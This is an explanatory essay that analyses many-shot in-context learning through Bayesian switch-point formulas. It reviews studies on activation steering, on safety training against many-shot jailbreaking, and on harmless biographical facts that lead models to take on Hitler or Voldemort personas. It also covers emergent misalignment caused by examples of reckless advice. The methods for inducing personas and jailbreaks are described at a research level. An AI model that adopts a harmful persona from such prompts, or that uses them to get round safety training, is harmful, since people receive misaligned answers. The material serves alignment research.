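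Some curves also fall, which none of the four formulas allows. In *Unveiling the Learning Mind of Language Models* (2025), the performance of four small open models rose and then declined as the number of examples grew. Even larger models' performance dropped sharply beyond 900 examples. *MachineLearningLM* (2025) reports that o3-mini, an early OpenAI reasoning model, gained only 1.8 percent in accuracy between 8 and 512 demonstrations and got worse between 64 and 512. A model with extra training for such prompts gained over 15 percent. Arora and colleagues also found that many models deteriorate near the end of their context window, and excluded the last tenth of it from their fits.

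When all demonstrations are identical, the probability predicted by the Bayesian law can't fall as more are added, however many tasks the law includes. This is because each demonstration shifts weight toward the tasks that predict it best. A decline must therefore come from a limit of the language model, such as trouble with long prompts, or from demonstrations that differ in quality.

There is evidence that label quality affects performance. *Scaling Laws for Many-Shot In-Context Learning with Self-Generated Annotations* (2025) tested GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini on prompts in which the models had labeled many of the demonstrations themselves. Performance on classification tasks typically peaked at 500 to 1,000 demonstrations. With correct labels throughout, both models kept improving beyond that point, so prompt length alone did not cause the decline. A Bayesian learner could show the same decline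 if it first recognized the task, then gathered enough evidence that the labels were unreliable and began to predict the errors too.

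## Does changing the prior move the switch point?

A fitted curve can't show that a model accumulates evidence, because other processes can produce the same curve. Intervening on the model is a stricter test. The Bayesian account adds the prior log-odds b to the evidence from n demonstrations, γn^β. If an intervention changes only b, the log-odds should shift by the same amount at every n, because each demonstration still adds as much evidence as before. The formula then predicts the new switch point.

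The next table returns to the earlier example, with a prior of 0.001 and γ = 0.5, and adds a constant to the log-odds:

| Added to the log-odds | Probability with no demonstrations | Switch point, β = 1 | Switch point, β = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| −2 | 0.0001 | 17.8 | 317 |
| 0 | 0.001 | 13.8 | 191 |
| +2 | 0.007 | 9.8 | 96 |
| +4 | 0.05 | 5.8 | 34 |

With constant evidence, equal changes in b move the switch point by equal amounts, four demonstrations in this example. With β = 0.5, the same changes move it by 62, 95 and 126 demonstrations. An experimenter who can change b in equal steps could therefore estimate β from the switch points, without relying on the shape of any single curve.

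Researchers have tried both activation steering, which acts on the model while it reads a prompt, and further training, which changes its weights.

### Why steering should add a constant

Each layer of a language model represents every token as a list of numbers called an activation. To find a steering direction, Bigelow and colleagues attach answers to persona questions and record the activation at the last token. The direction is the average activation for answers that fit the persona minus the average for answers that don't. They then add this direction, multiplied by a strength m, to the activations at one layer while the model answers new questions. A positive m pushes the model toward the persona, and a negative m pushes it away. Steering worked best at layer 12 in Llama-3.1-8B, layer 14 in Qwen-2.5-7B and layer 20 in Gemma-2-9B.

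The expected effect rests on the *linear representation hypothesis*, the idea that networks represent a concept as a direction in the space of activations. If so, a weighted sum of the numbers in the activation v gives the log-odds of the persona, which we can write as w·v + c. Steering replaces v with v + md, where d is the steering direction:

w·(v + md) + c = (w·v + c) + m(w·d)

The first part is the log-odds without steering. The second part is proportional to m and does not depend on the prompt. With a = w·d, the full formula and its switch point become

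log-odds = am + b + γn^β

n* = (−(am + b)/γ)^(1/β)

If am equals −b, the switch point is zero, and steering alone brings the probability to one half.

*Towards Understanding Steering Strength* (Taimeskhanov, Vaiter and Garreau, 2026) supports the linear step with a simplified model in which a single linear map turns each activation into scores for the possible next tokens. Steering in this model changes the log-odds between any two tokens in proportion to its strength. The total probability of the tokens that express the target concept rises in an S-shape, but the probability of most single tokens rises to a peak and then declines, because the few tokens that gain most from steering eventually take probability from the rest. Taimeskhanov and colleagues checked their predictions on eleven language models. Their proof assumes that steering acts just before the final linear map, whereas Bigelow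 and colleagues steer at a middle layer, which is followed by many nonlinear steps, so the constant shift is still a hypothesis to test in real models.

### What steering did to the curves

As predicted, Llama-3.1-8B adopted the personas after fewer demonstrations with positive steering and after more with negative steering. At a fixed number of demonstrations, the probability of the answer that fit the persona rose in an S-shape as steering strength increased. The formula also predicted the switch points at strengths left out of the fit, with the correlations of 0.91 to 0.97 given earlier. For Llama-3.1-70B, the correlation for the probabilities was 0.98.

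Bigelow and colleagues use one γ and one β for all steering strengths, so the strength can enter only through am. This makes their results more informative about the prior than a fit to a single curve would be. If steering had greatly changed how much each demonstration adds, the formula would have mispredicted many switch points, though a smaller change could still go unnoticed. Letting γ vary with m would show how close to parallel the lines are, but they do not report such a fit.

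Behavior alone also can't show that the constant is a prior. Bigelow and colleagues describe the effect as a changed prior because it doesn't depend on the input. But steering could add the same constant after the model has weighed the demonstrations, by pushing the answer toward whatever the persona would say. It can't simply favor the word "Yes", since "Yes" fits the persona in only half of the questions.

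Steering differs from adding demonstrations, at least in the formula. If each demonstration added the same amount of evidence, a push of am would be equivalent to adding am/γ demonstrations to any prompt. When β is below 1, the number of demonstrations needed to match the push grows with the length of the prompt. For example, a push of 2 that moves the switch point from 191 to 96 replaces 95 demonstrations.

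One side experiment fits less well with a constant shift. Bigelow and colleagues also computed steering directions from prompts that already contained demonstrations. A single demonstration changed the direction abruptly, and after rescaling to equal length, the new directions had a weaker effect than the original one. If the persona had one fixed direction, demonstrations should not have changed it so much. The researchers call the result counterintuitive and do not explain it.

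### Where steering stops working

The constant shift holds only for moderate steering strengths. For Llama-3.1-8B, the S-shaped response held between −3 and 3 for psychopathy, Machiavellianism and narcissism, and between −1.5 and 1.5 for the two nihilistic personas. Beyond a threshold that varied by persona, the probability of a fitting answer moved toward one half, even after many demonstrations, but the formula predicts near-certainty for strong positive steering.

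An average probability of one half could mean that the model is undecided on each question, or that it gives the same answer to every question because a very large added vector overrides the prompt. A model that always answered "Yes" would average one half, because the persona sets are balanced between "Yes" and "No" questions. Looking at the two kinds of question separately would show which explanation is right.

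Steering had no clear effect in a smaller model, phi-4-mini. Bigelow and colleagues suggest that the model may represent the persona nonlinearly, that their method for finding the steering direction may have failed, or that the model may have no distinct representation of the persona to steer.

Ackerman and Panickssery had no more success using steering to defend Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct against many-shot jailbreaking. Their directions represented whether the user or the assistant was speaking, rather than a persona. Weak steering didn't help, and strong steering disrupted ordinary in-context learning along with the unwanted behavior. The clean results in the persona experiments therefore depend on finding a suitable direction, which may not exist for every behavior.

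### Safety training raises the intercept

After a language model learns to predict text, post-training usually teaches it to follow instructions and refuse harmful requests. Supervised training uses example responses, and reinforcement learning rewards the model's good responses. Anil and colleagues measured many-shot curves at several stages of both. On a log-log plot of NLL, training raised the intercept, which represents C in the power law, but did not reduce the exponent α. The unwanted answers became less likely without demonstrations, but adding demonstrations still made them more likely.

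They then trained models to give harmless responses after up to ten harmful demonstrations, and tested them with up to 30. The intercept rose again, but the exponent stayed largely the same and the floor K didn't change significantly.

This looks like the Bayesian prediction of a lower prior with an unchanged evidence rate, but on a log-log plot parallel lines mean something else. Take an invented case in which the NLL of an unwanted answer falls from 120 after one demonstration to 100 after 32, which gives an exponent of 0.053 if K is zero. Training then raises the first value to 160:

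| | NLL after 1 demonstration | NLL after 32 | Drop | Exponent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 120 | 100 | 20 | 0.053 |
| Only the prior changes | 160 | 140 | 20 | 0.039 |
| Only C changes | 160 | 133 | 27 | 0.053 |

A lower prior adds the same amount to the NLL at every point before the switch. The demonstrations still take 20 off the NLL, but 20 is a smaller share of 160, so the fitted exponent falls. If the floor is free to vary, the added amount raises K instead. For the exponent to stay the same, the demonstrations must take off more than before. Taken literally, Anil and colleagues' result means that training made the behavior rarer and also increased the effect of each demonstration.

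Wolf and colleagues' estimate of a higher evidence rate after training on human feedback is consistent with this, but the support is weak because exponents of 0.053 and 0.039 are hard to tell apart in noisy data.

Much of the rise may also reflect a change in the model's writing style rather than its behavior. During the targeted reinforcement learning, the NLL rose for *harmless* answers too. Anil and colleagues suggest that the trained model's style had moved away from that of the test answers. The same shift would raise the intercept for harmful test answers, even if the model gave harmful answers as often as before.

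They did rule out a change in the model's effective temperature as the explanation. Reinforcement learning can change this temperature, making all of the model's probabilities more or less extreme. On a yes/no question, this would multiply b and γ by the same factor, so the curve would change but the switch point −b/γ would not. When they adjusted the temperature to compensate, the best setting reversed only a small part of the rise in the intercept.

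### Training can change more than the prior

Arora and colleagues could look at priors more directly, because their Bayesian law has separate parameters for the prior and for the probability of an example under each task. They trained their small networks further on one of the five sources. Small amounts of this supervised training mostly changed the prior. Past a certain amount, the prior shifted abruptly to the favored source, and larger networks needed more training to reach that point. Heavier training also lowered the probabilities the networks gave to correct examples from the other four sources.

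Direct preference optimization (DPO) had a broader effect, lowering the probability of correct examples from all five sources, including the favored one. DPO trains a model on pairs of outputs, raising the probability of the preferred one relative to the rejected one. Here the preferred text came from the favored source and the rejected text from one of the others. A known weakness of the method is that it can widen the gap between the two outputs while making both less likely. All the formulas fitted worse with more DPO. The Bayesian law's average error rose from 0.054 with the least training to 0.119 with the most.

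A prior-only account does not predict this. In the two-task law, the evidence rate is K·ln(P+/P−), where K is the learning coefficient, not the floor, and P+ is the probability of an example under the target. If training lowered P+ from 0.9 to 0.6 in the earlier example, the evidence rate would fall from 0.55 to 0.35 and the switch would come after 13.3 demonstrations instead of 8.4. Cutting the prior from 0.01 to 0.0007 would cause the same delay. A later switch therefore doesn't show that the prior fell, but the plateau helps to separate the two causes, because it would drop to 0.6 only if P+ fell.

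Arora and colleagues also compared two versions of Llama 3.1 8B: Base, which has had no post-training, and Instruct, which has. The fitted priors for the three personas and for harmful requests were lower in Instruct, but belief in these behaviors still approached certainty as demonstrations accumulated. They conclude that instruction tuning changes only the prior over tasks and leaves task knowledge alone. Their other fitted values don't support the word "only":

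| Question set | Coefficient K, Base | Coefficient K, Instruct | Plateau P+, Base | Plateau P+, Instruct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Machiavellianism | 0.160 | 0.067 | 0.61–0.62 | 0.99–1.00 |
| Narcissism | 0.109 | 0.026 | 0.53–0.62 | 0.98–1.00 |
| Psychopathy | 0.155 | 0.064 | 0.61–0.63 | 0.99–1.00 |
| Harmful requests | 0.015 | 0.035 | 0.85 | 0.39 |

The persona ranges cover both the trait and its opposite, which Arora and colleagues fitted together. Even at its plateau, the Base model answers these questions only a little better than chance, while the Instruct model is nearly perfect.

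The rate at which evidence builds up depends on the ratio P+/P− as well as on K, so the lower K in Instruct doesn't imply a lower rate. If the opposite persona gives each answer with the remaining probability, the evidence rate for Machiavellianism is about 0.08 in Base (a plateau of 0.62) and 0.31 in Instruct (a plateau of 0.99). These estimates are rough because they depend heavily on how close the plateau is to 1, but like Wolf and colleagues' estimate, they suggest that post-training can raise the evidence rate.

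For harmful requests, the most noticeable change was that the plateau fell by more than half, which is not the same as a drop in the prior. The law fits these requests poorly, so the exact values are uncertain.

### A case where the slope changed

Ackerman and Panickssery trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on about 4,000 examples, mixing ordinary conversations with many-shot prompts that end in an appropriate response. The slope changed, contrary to the earlier finding. The next table compares the model before and after training, with the same input filter both times. The values describe straight lines fitted to the logarithm of the NLL per token, so a negative slope means that demonstrations make the unwanted answer more likely.

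| Question set | Slope before | Slope after | Intercept before | Intercept after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful requests, first set | −0.022 | −0.013 | 0.05 | 0.10 |
| Harmful requests, second set | −0.003 | 0.003 | 0.18 | 0.21 |
| Harmful requests, third set | −0.007 | 0.001 | 0.19 | 0.18 |
| Insults | −0.013 | 0.005 | 0.37 | 0.37 |

In three of the four sets, demonstrations no longer made the unwanted answer more likely. The intercepts barely moved in two sets and rose modestly in the other two. Without the filter, two AI judges rated 3 to 4 percent of the original model's responses to the insult prompts as appropriate after 48 demonstrations, compared with 97 to 100 percent for the trained model. Training did not weaken in-context learning in general. The trained model did as well as the original at labeling digits as odd or even, a task it could learn only from examples.

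The Bayesian account can explain this as the addition of a new hypothesis rather than a change in the prior. The training may have taught the model that a prompt can show an assistant misbehaving and still call for a proper response at the end. This hypothesis predicts the same demonstrations as the hypothesis that the assistant is ill-behaved, so the demonstrations can't favor either one, and the evidence rate between them is zero.

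The two studies differ in ways that could explain their results. Ackerman and Panickssery attribute their result to the variety of formats in their training examples, without which the effect did not extend beyond the training set. Prompt length may also matter. Anil and colleagues trained on up to ten demonstrations and tested on up to 30, whereas Ackerman and Panickssery trained on up to 49 or 65, depending on the behavior, and tested on no more than 48. They therefore measured flat slopes only at lengths the model had trained on. Llama's 8,192-token context window in their setup left little room for longer prompts.

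### How much delay a lower prior buys

Anil and colleagues note that the number of demonstrations needed grows exponentially with the intercept. In Wolf and colleagues' formula, making a behavior a thousand times rarer adds only a fixed number of sentences. These claims seem to disagree partly because they use different units. Raising the intercept by one unit on the logarithmic NLL axis multiplies C by a constant, whereas making a behavior a thousand times rarer adds 6.9 to the magnitude of its log-odds.

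For a fair comparison, suppose training multiplies the prior log-odds by s in the Bayesian formula, and multiplies C by s in the power law. For an unlikely behavior these are similar changes, since the NLL is then close to the log-odds with the sign reversed. The results are:

- Bayesian formula: the switch point is multiplied by s^(1/β).
- Power law with K = 0: the number of demonstrations needed to reach any given NLL is multiplied by s^(1/α).

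Both are powers of s, so neither formula makes the delay exponential in s. The size of the delay depends on the exponents, which Bigelow and colleagues' derivation links through β = 1 − α. With s = 2, the delays are:

| α | β = 1 − α | Bayesian formula | Power law |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.9 | 2.2 times | 1,024 times |
| 0.3 | 0.7 | 2.7 times | 10 times |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 4 times | 4 times |
| 0.7 | 0.3 | 10 times | 2.7 times |

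The power-law and Bayesian forecasts agree only when both exponents are one half. With a small α, the power law makes safety training look very effective, while the Bayesian formula implies that it only doubles the number of shots before the switch. Small exponents are typical of long answers, whose NLL mostly reflects wording, so the more reassuring forecast is based on the least suitable data.

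Doubling the prior log-odds is also a large change, for example from a probability of 0.001 to one in a million. Whether training could delay a switch beyond the end of the context window depends on how evidence grows. If each yes/no question takes 40 tokens, a window of a million tokens holds 25,000 questions. With γ = 0.5 and constant evidence per demonstration, the prior would have to be below about 10^−5,400 to prevent a switch within that window. With square-root growth, a prior of 10^−34 would be enough. If each doubling of the number of demonstrations added 1 to the log-odds, a probability of one in two million after the first demonstration would be enough. No training method could achieve the 10^−5,400 prior, but one in two million is plausible.

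Training that only lowers a prior delays the switch but doesn't prevent it unless the context window fills first. Lowering the evidence rate γ also delays the switch. The switch point depends on the ratio of b to γ, so halving γ delays the switch as much as squaring a small prior. If γ falls to zero, no number of demonstrations will cause the switch. Anil and colleagues reach a similar conclusion from the power law: an effective defense should reduce the exponent or raise the floor K. A higher floor limits how likely the behavior can become, however strongly the demonstrations support it.

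## Do whole personas switch in the same way?

In the yes/no persona questions, the demonstrations and the test have the same form, so a model could score well by learning a narrow rule about such statements without taking on a character. A broad persona is a harder test of the Bayesian account. The demonstrations are biographical facts, such as a birthplace or favorite music, and the experimenter measures behavior the facts don't cover, such as opinions on politics. If the answers still change along an S-curve, that is better evidence that the examples raise the probability of a hidden hypothesis about who is speaking.

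### Harmless facts about one person

Berczi, Kim and colleagues ran this test in *In-context learning alone can induce weird generalisation* (2026). They wrote questions and answers about Adolf Hitler that were true, harmless and not enough to identify him individually. One answer mentions a birthplace in Austria near the German border. They put up to 32 of these facts in a prompt and then asked one of ten questions. Five were about identity, such as the speaker's name and year of birth. The other five tested alignment, meaning how well the model's answers fit the harmless behavior its developers want, with questions such as what it would do as ruler of the world and what it thinks about women and men. They asked each question 20 times, so every point on a curve is based on 100 answers. They used GPT-4o-mini to judge whether the identity answers matched Hitler and to score the other answers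 for alignment from 0 to 100.

In Llama 3.3 70B, the share of matching identity answers rose along an S-curve, passing one half at about six facts and coming close to 100 percent by 15. GPT-4.1 leveled off near 90 percent. Qwen3-Next 80B was less sensitive than Llama, and GPT-OSS 120B was the most resistant. The belief dynamics formula of Bigelow and colleagues fit the Llama curve well, but each share came from 100 sampled answers, which is too few to measure the two ends of a curve precisely, and growth rules differ most there.

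The identity questions are also close to the facts, since a model that recognizes the figure can supply the mother's name from memory. The alignment questions are the real test, and their scores fell as the identity rose:

| Model and questions | Without facts | With facts |
|---|---|---|
| Llama, five main questions, as summarized | about 92 | about 53 |
| Llama, five main questions, 32 facts | – | 20–30 |
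| Llama, wider set of 38 questions | about 91 | about 74 |
| Llama, emergent-misalignment questions in the wider set | about 91 | about 68 |
| GPT-4.1, five main questions, 32 facts | – | 70–80 |

The first two rows seem to conflict. The post gives no number of facts for the score of 53, but mentions it alongside a switch after 5 to 10 facts, so the score may have kept falling as more facts were added. Or "20–30%" may be the share of answers judged to be aligned, not an average score. The drop is smaller on the wider set because the persona makes little difference to the answers to many of its questions, especially those about AI and society. The fall from 92 to 53 was therefore measured on questions that are unusually sensitive to the persona.

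The full paper by Kim, Berczi and Ududec covers nine personas and thirteen models. Adoption again followed an S-curve and passed one half after 3 to 10 facts. Models fully adopted harmless personas with almost no misalignment, but models that adopted harmful ones expressed those personas' characteristic views on unrelated questions, at rates of up to 80 percent. This is the most convincing result of the series because if a long run of personal questions simply weakened a model's safety training, the harmless personas should have caused misalignment too.

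### How one broad hypothesis can beat many narrow ones

Berczi and colleagues write the log-odds of a persona as the sum of a prior, a shift from fine-tuning (further training on a small set of examples) and a shift from the prompt. They also explain why the model should infer a whole character instead of learning each answer separately. One persona covers all the facts, whereas a narrow rule, such as "give this answer to the question about birthplace", covers only one, so each new fact needs another rule.

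Suppose, with invented numbers, that each narrow rule has a prior probability of 1 in 100 and predicts its answer with certainty, while the persona has a prior of one in a million and gives each answer a probability of one half. After three facts, the narrow rules are ahead by 8 to 1, because three of them together also have a prior of one in a million and they predict the answers better. After four facts, the persona is ahead by about 6 to 1, and each further fact multiplies its lead by 50. Statisticians call this effect a *Bayesian Occam's razor*. It matters for behavior because the persona, unlike the narrow rules, affects what the model would do as ruler of the world.

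Before these experiments, Choi and Li (2024) had already treated persona prompting as Bayesian inference. In *Beyond Helpfulness and Harmlessness*, they used likelihood ratios to choose the examples that best bring out a given persona.

On this reading, facts with no coherent character behind them should have no broad effect. Berczi and colleagues tested sets of examples about German cities, Israeli dishes and bird names. They saw essentially no persona shift with up to 90 examples, which they take as support for the account. But in the earlier work that these sets come from, fine-tuning on them did change behavior broadly. For example, a model fine-tuned on archaic bird names answered like someone living in the 1800s. So a suitable broad hypothesis seems to exist, at least for the bird names. A better explanation may be that each example adds little evidence for it, since a modern assistant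 could also list old bird names if asked.

Which model is more susceptible also depends on the persona. The film character the Terminator is a killer in 1984 and a protector in 1995, and Berczi and colleagues used the year in the prompt to select one or the other. With the 1984 version, GPT-4.1 gave evil responses about 44 percent of the time after a single example and leveled off at 70 to 79 percent. Llama reached only about 30 percent after 32 examples. Llama had been more susceptible with the Hitler persona, so a difference in the models' general tendency to follow the prompt can't explain both results. Different priors for each persona could explain them, but nobody has measured those priors independently.

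### Famous and obscure figures

Sturgeon, Africa and Black (2026), in *When Role-playing, Do Models Believe What They Say?*, applied the same method to 15 other personas on Llama 3.3 70B. Ten were historical figures, such as Charles Darwin and Marie Curie, and five were generic characters, such as a Victorian spiritualist. These are the averages:

| Facts in the prompt | Identity adoption | Worldview score (0–100) |
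|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0% | 5.3 |
| 4 | 0.3% | 3.2 |
| 6 | 10.4% | 4.9 |
| 10 | 25.1% | 13.1 |
| 15 | 37.3% | 25.5 |
| 20 | 46.9% | 28.4 |
| 32 | 50.4% | 30.4 |

The worldview score measures how much the answers to open-ended questions sound like the persona. Both columns stay low for the first few facts, as the account predicts for unlikely hypotheses, but then rise much more gradually than the Hitler curve.

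Much of the difference comes from averaging across personas. More famous figures reached 80 to 100 percent adoption, while more obscure ones stayed at zero, so the plateau near one half mainly reflects which personas the model adopted. Fame could raise both the prior and the evidence rate, because a model can recognize a telling detail only if it has learned about the person's life. Some of the zeros may occur because the persona is a generic character, with no well-known name or birthplace for the model to infer.

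### Evidence against a persona

If facts add evidence for a persona, contrary examples should count against it. Berczi and colleagues found that such examples slowed the switch to the Hitler persona. They also tested whether contrary examples could undo fine-tuning. They trained GPT-4.1 on 90 of the Hitler facts for five epochs, each a full pass through the data, and then gave it prompts in which an AI assistant denied having a birthplace or wearing glasses. After two epochs, the model identified as Hitler 71 percent of the time without contrary examples, and adding them recovered 68 percent of the alignment gap. After five epochs, it identified as Hitler 99 percent of the time without them, and adding them recovered only 14 percent.

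Berczi and colleagues suggest that the prior eventually becomes so concentrated that the prompt can't shift it. But an unchanged effect on the log-odds would produce much the same pattern. Identity rates of 71 and 99 percent correspond to log-odds of 0.9 and 4.6. If the contrary examples subtracted 3 from each, the rates would fall to 11 and 83 percent, relative drops of 85 and 16 percent. This comparison is rough because the measured recovery concerns alignment, not identity, but the results don't show that the five-epoch model resisted evidence more strongly. Testing more contrary examples would help to distinguish the two explanations. If the effect is unchanged, enough examples should switch the five-epoch model too, unless their evidence levels off.

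In the models trained for one or two epochs, the first four to eight contrary examples made the Hitler persona *more* likely, the opposite of the expected effect. Berczi and colleagues think the question-and-answer format acted as a cue for the fine-tuning data before the content of the answers took effect. *Conditional misalignment* (2026) makes this plausible by showing that fine-tuned models that looked aligned in ordinary tests misbehaved again when the tests included cues from the training context.

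The log-odds formula can account for this if the format also counts as evidence. Suppose that recognizing the format adds 2 to the persona's log-odds once, and each contrary answer subtracts 0.2. The persona would then be more likely than at the start until the tenth example, and less likely after that. This is an explanation after the fact, but researchers could test it by giving the same contrary answers in a format unlike the training data, which should make the early rise disappear.

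### Two personas in one prompt

Berczi and colleagues also mixed Hitler facts with an equal number of ordinary assistant answers, and put start and end tags around only the Hitler facts. The model adopted the Hitler persona almost every time when the final question had the tags, and stayed closer to the assistant when it didn't. Tagging the assistant answers instead reversed the pattern, so the persona depended on the tags as well as the content.

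A single log-odds value for "Hitler is speaking" can't explain this, because one kind of example would raise it, the other would lower it, and the format of the final question would make no difference. The Bayesian account needs a richer hypothesis, such as "Hitler answers the tagged questions and an assistant answers the rest". That hypothesis predicts every example in the prompt, whereas a hypothesis with only one speaker predicts only half of them.

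The results are more complicated in a version of GPT-4.1 that Berczi and colleagues fine-tuned to adopt the persona only when it saw the tags. Tagged contrary examples cut its identity rate from 60 percent to zero, but untagged ones raised it to 72 percent. They conclude that the model keeps separate beliefs for tagged and untagged text, and that untagged contrary examples strengthen the relative evidence for the tagged persona.

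But if the beliefs were fully separate, the untagged examples should have left the rate at 60 percent. If the model also gave some weight to the possibility that Hitler answers everything, those examples should have lowered it. The increase may be noise. If each rate comes from 100 answers, as in the main experiment, a difference this large would arise by chance about 7 percent of the time.

Other work suggests that behavior learned in one context usually spreads at least partly to others. Zhao, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *The Persona Hierarchy Model*, propose that a shared default persona influences a model in every context. They fine-tuned Qwen3-4B to accept harmful requests in prompts with no special instructions. When they then instructed it to refuse such requests, it still accepted 26 percent, while the original model accepted none. Across 120 fine-tuned models, a learned behavior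 tended to stay in its training context if the model's activations there differed strongly from its default ones. An unusual tag might therefore confine a persona to its context better than an ordinary instruction would, although the experiments varied instructions, not tags.

### Bad advice that spreads

In a related effect called *emergent misalignment*, training a model on one narrow kind of bad behavior, such as writing insecure code, makes it misbehave on unrelated questions. In *Emergent Misalignment via In-Context Learning*, Nikita Afonin and colleagues reported that examples in a prompt can have the same effect. In *Harmful Content Is Not Enough*, Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026) examined when this happens. They gave Gemini 3.1 Pro eight examples of reckless advice about money or extreme sports, followed by one of 64 other questions. About 31 percent of its answers were misaligned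 after the financial examples and 32 percent after the sports examples. On the 35 questions with no link to money, danger, health or crime, the rates were still 29 and 31 percent.

When Liu and colleagues presented the same advice as excerpts from documents, the rates fell below 1 percent. This fits the Bayesian account, because a document is evidence about its author, not about who will answer the next question. When they instead placed the bad advice in the chat history as the assistant's own earlier replies, only 1 to 5 percent of Gemini's answers to a separate set of 35 questions were misaligned. The rate rose to between 46 and 52 percent if the final message asked the model to continue the pattern. This fits the account less well, because if the model were simply inferring its own character, its earlier replies should have been strong evidence even without that request.

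The effect also varies widely between models. Grok 4.1 gave misaligned answers 11 percent of the time after the financial examples. GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.8 and Qwen3.5 gave none in a smaller test, and several open models showed no consistent effect, even with 128 examples.

Beyond the first four examples, adding more did not clearly strengthen the effect in Gemini:

| Examples | 2 | 4 | 8 | 16 | 32 | 48 | 64 |
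|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Misaligned answers, financial advice | 41% | 40% | 40% | 27% | 9% | 14% | 8% |
| Misaligned answers, false beliefs | 3% | 16% | 14% | 17% | 16% | 9% | 13% |

If every example added evidence for a reckless persona, the first row could not fall. Refusals increased in the longer prompts, so the model may have come to favor another hypothesis, such as that someone was trying to manipulate it. The data can't confirm this because they come from a single set of examples, and Liu and colleagues note that the choice of examples or the length of the prompt could also explain the decline.

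Examples can affect a model's behavior even when they are harmless and meaningless. In *I Am Large, I Contain Multitudes*, Feng and Radmard (2025) showed that models can infer information about a past persona from "Yes" and "No" answers to nonsensical, innocuous questions, and then act on it when answering questions about safety.

### Is the model only playing a role?

A reader who tried to replicate the Hitler experiment found that Llama often detected the setup. In one reply, after 15 facts, Llama wrote that the user seemed to be piecing together someone's profile. Berczi and colleagues answered that they had seen the same behavior, and that personas induced by examples in a prompt are largely role-play.

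Berczi, Kim and colleagues followed this up in *Personascope* (2026), which scores two things from 0 to 1. Adoption depth measures how fully a model speaks as the persona, including whether it stays in character when asked to step out of it. Value drift measures how far its behavior moves toward harm. These are the scores for GPT-4.1 as Lord Voldemort, the villain of the Harry Potter books:

| Method | Adoption depth | Value drift |
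|---|---|---|
| 32 examples in the prompt | 0.48 | 0.09 |
| Fine-tuning with tags | 0.59 | 0.09 |
| Fine-tuning without tags | 0.72 | 0.41 |
| Direct instruction to be Voldemort and stay in character | 0.99 | 0.64 |

All four versions called themselves Voldemort, but the version made with examples refused to help when asked how a leader could silence critical journalists. Claude Haiku 4.5 barely changed when given examples.

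Sturgeon and colleagues trained a *truth probe*, a simple classifier that tells true statements from false ones by the model's activations. They applied it to false claims that a persona would have believed, such as Darwin's belief that a substance called the aether carries light. After 32 facts about the persona, the probe gave these claims somewhat higher truth scores than other false claims on the same topics, but the scores were still close. In Llama, facts taken at random from the other personas produced about three-quarters of this difference. Much of the shift may therefore reflect a general hypothesis like "someone from the past is speaking" rather than the identity of one person. In the smaller Qwen3 8B, only facts about the matching persona had a positive effect.

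Role-play can fit within the Bayesian account. "An assistant is playing Hitler" is itself a hypothesis about what produced the text, and it predicts the same biographical answers as "Hitler is speaking", so the facts can't distinguish the two. If role-play starts out a thousand times more likely, it will still be a thousand times more likely after 32 facts, even though both will have become far more likely relative to "an ordinary assistant is answering". The identity curve would look the same under either hypothesis.

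The two hypotheses also differ on what a model can still do while in a persona. An assistant playing a part can stop when asked, refuse a dangerous request and keep its knowledge of modern science. In *Personascope*, models that had picked up a persona from examples mostly left the role when asked, and GPT-4.1 showed little value drift. When directly instructed to be Voldemort, GPT-4.1 stayed in character and moved much further toward harm. Role-play also helps explain this difference. The bare statement "You are Lord Voldemort" gave a value drift of 0.18, compared with 0.64 when the prompt also asked the model to answer in character. The added request gives little information about Voldemort, but it specifies how far the performance should extend.

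Role-play is a competing explanation for the switch if the model identifies the person the facts describe in one step and adopts that identity in another. For example, it might identify Hitler after three facts but answer as him only after six. The midpoint of the curve would then reflect the model's tendency to role-play, not the point at which its belief reaches one half. Researchers could test this by asking the model both "Whom do these answers describe?" and "Who are you?" after each added fact. If the curve for the first question rises well before the curve for the second, something besides evidence about the figure helps set the switch point.

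## Do language models update on examples as Bayes' rule requires?

It is difficult to use personas to test whether a model follows Bayes' rule, because nobody knows how probable each answer is under each hypothesis. With coins and dice, researchers can calculate the correct prediction and compare it with the model's.

The standard Bayesian account treats the examples in a prompt as *exchangeable*, meaning that every order of the same examples is equally probable. By a theorem of Bruno de Finetti, an endless sequence is exchangeable exactly when it can be described as independent draws from one fixed but unknown source. A model that infers a fixed latent task should therefore meet three conditions:

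- The order of the examples makes no difference.
- Old and new examples count equally.
- Predictions do not drift, on average, when the model's own samples are added to the prompt. This is the *martingale property*.

A coin illustrates the third condition. A learner who considers every bias equally likely, and has seen three heads in four flips, gives heads a probability of 2/3. Suppose the learner then simulates the next flip using that probability. Heads would raise the prediction to 5/7, and tails would lower it to 4/7. The average prediction is still 2/3 × 5/7 + 1/3 × 4/7 = 2/3, because the simulated flip contains no new information about the coin.

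### Poor priors and short memories

In *Enough Coin Flips Can Make LLMs Act Bayesian*, Gupta, Corona and colleagues (2025) first measured what small open models predict before seeing any coin flips. Across 50 wordings of the prompt, every model favored heads. Models without instruction tuning gave heads a probability of roughly 60 to 80 percent even when the prompt stated a different bias.

Showing the models example flips worked better than stating the coin's bias in the prompt. Three flips brought Llama-3.1-8B much closer to the true bias, though a gap remained after 100 flips. Part of that gap is unavoidable, since 100 flips of a fair coin give an estimate off by about 4 percentage points on average. Gupta and colleagues conclude that most of the models' errors come from bad priors rather than bad updating.

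They then changed the coin partway through. It landed heads 75 percent of the time for the first 50 flips and 25 percent for the next 50. Ordinary Bayesian updating adapted too slowly to match the models. A better match came from a filter that multiplies its running counts of heads and tails by a discount factor before adding each new flip. The papers call this factor γ, but here it is λ, to keep it apart from the evidence rate. If λ is 1, nothing is forgotten. If λ is below 1, all past flips together can never carry more weight than 1/(1 − λ) new ones:

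| Model | Fitted λ | Maximum weight, in flips |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-2B | 0.49 | 2.0 |
| Gemma-2-2B, instruction-tuned | 0.31 | 1.4 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.88 | 8.4 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, instruction-tuned | 0.47 | 1.9 |
| Mistral-7B | 0.69 | 3.2 |
| Mistral-7B, instruction-tuned | 0.91 | 11.2 |

These values of λ discount earlier flips heavily, though Gupta and colleagues describe the discount as slight. At λ = 0.47, the latest flip alone makes up 53 percent of the estimate. For a coin that lands heads 75 percent of the time, the estimate would have a standard deviation of 26 percentage points, however many flips came before. That is hard to reconcile with predictions that keep improving as flips accumulate. Some of the fitted forgetting may instead be a tendency to copy the latest flip.

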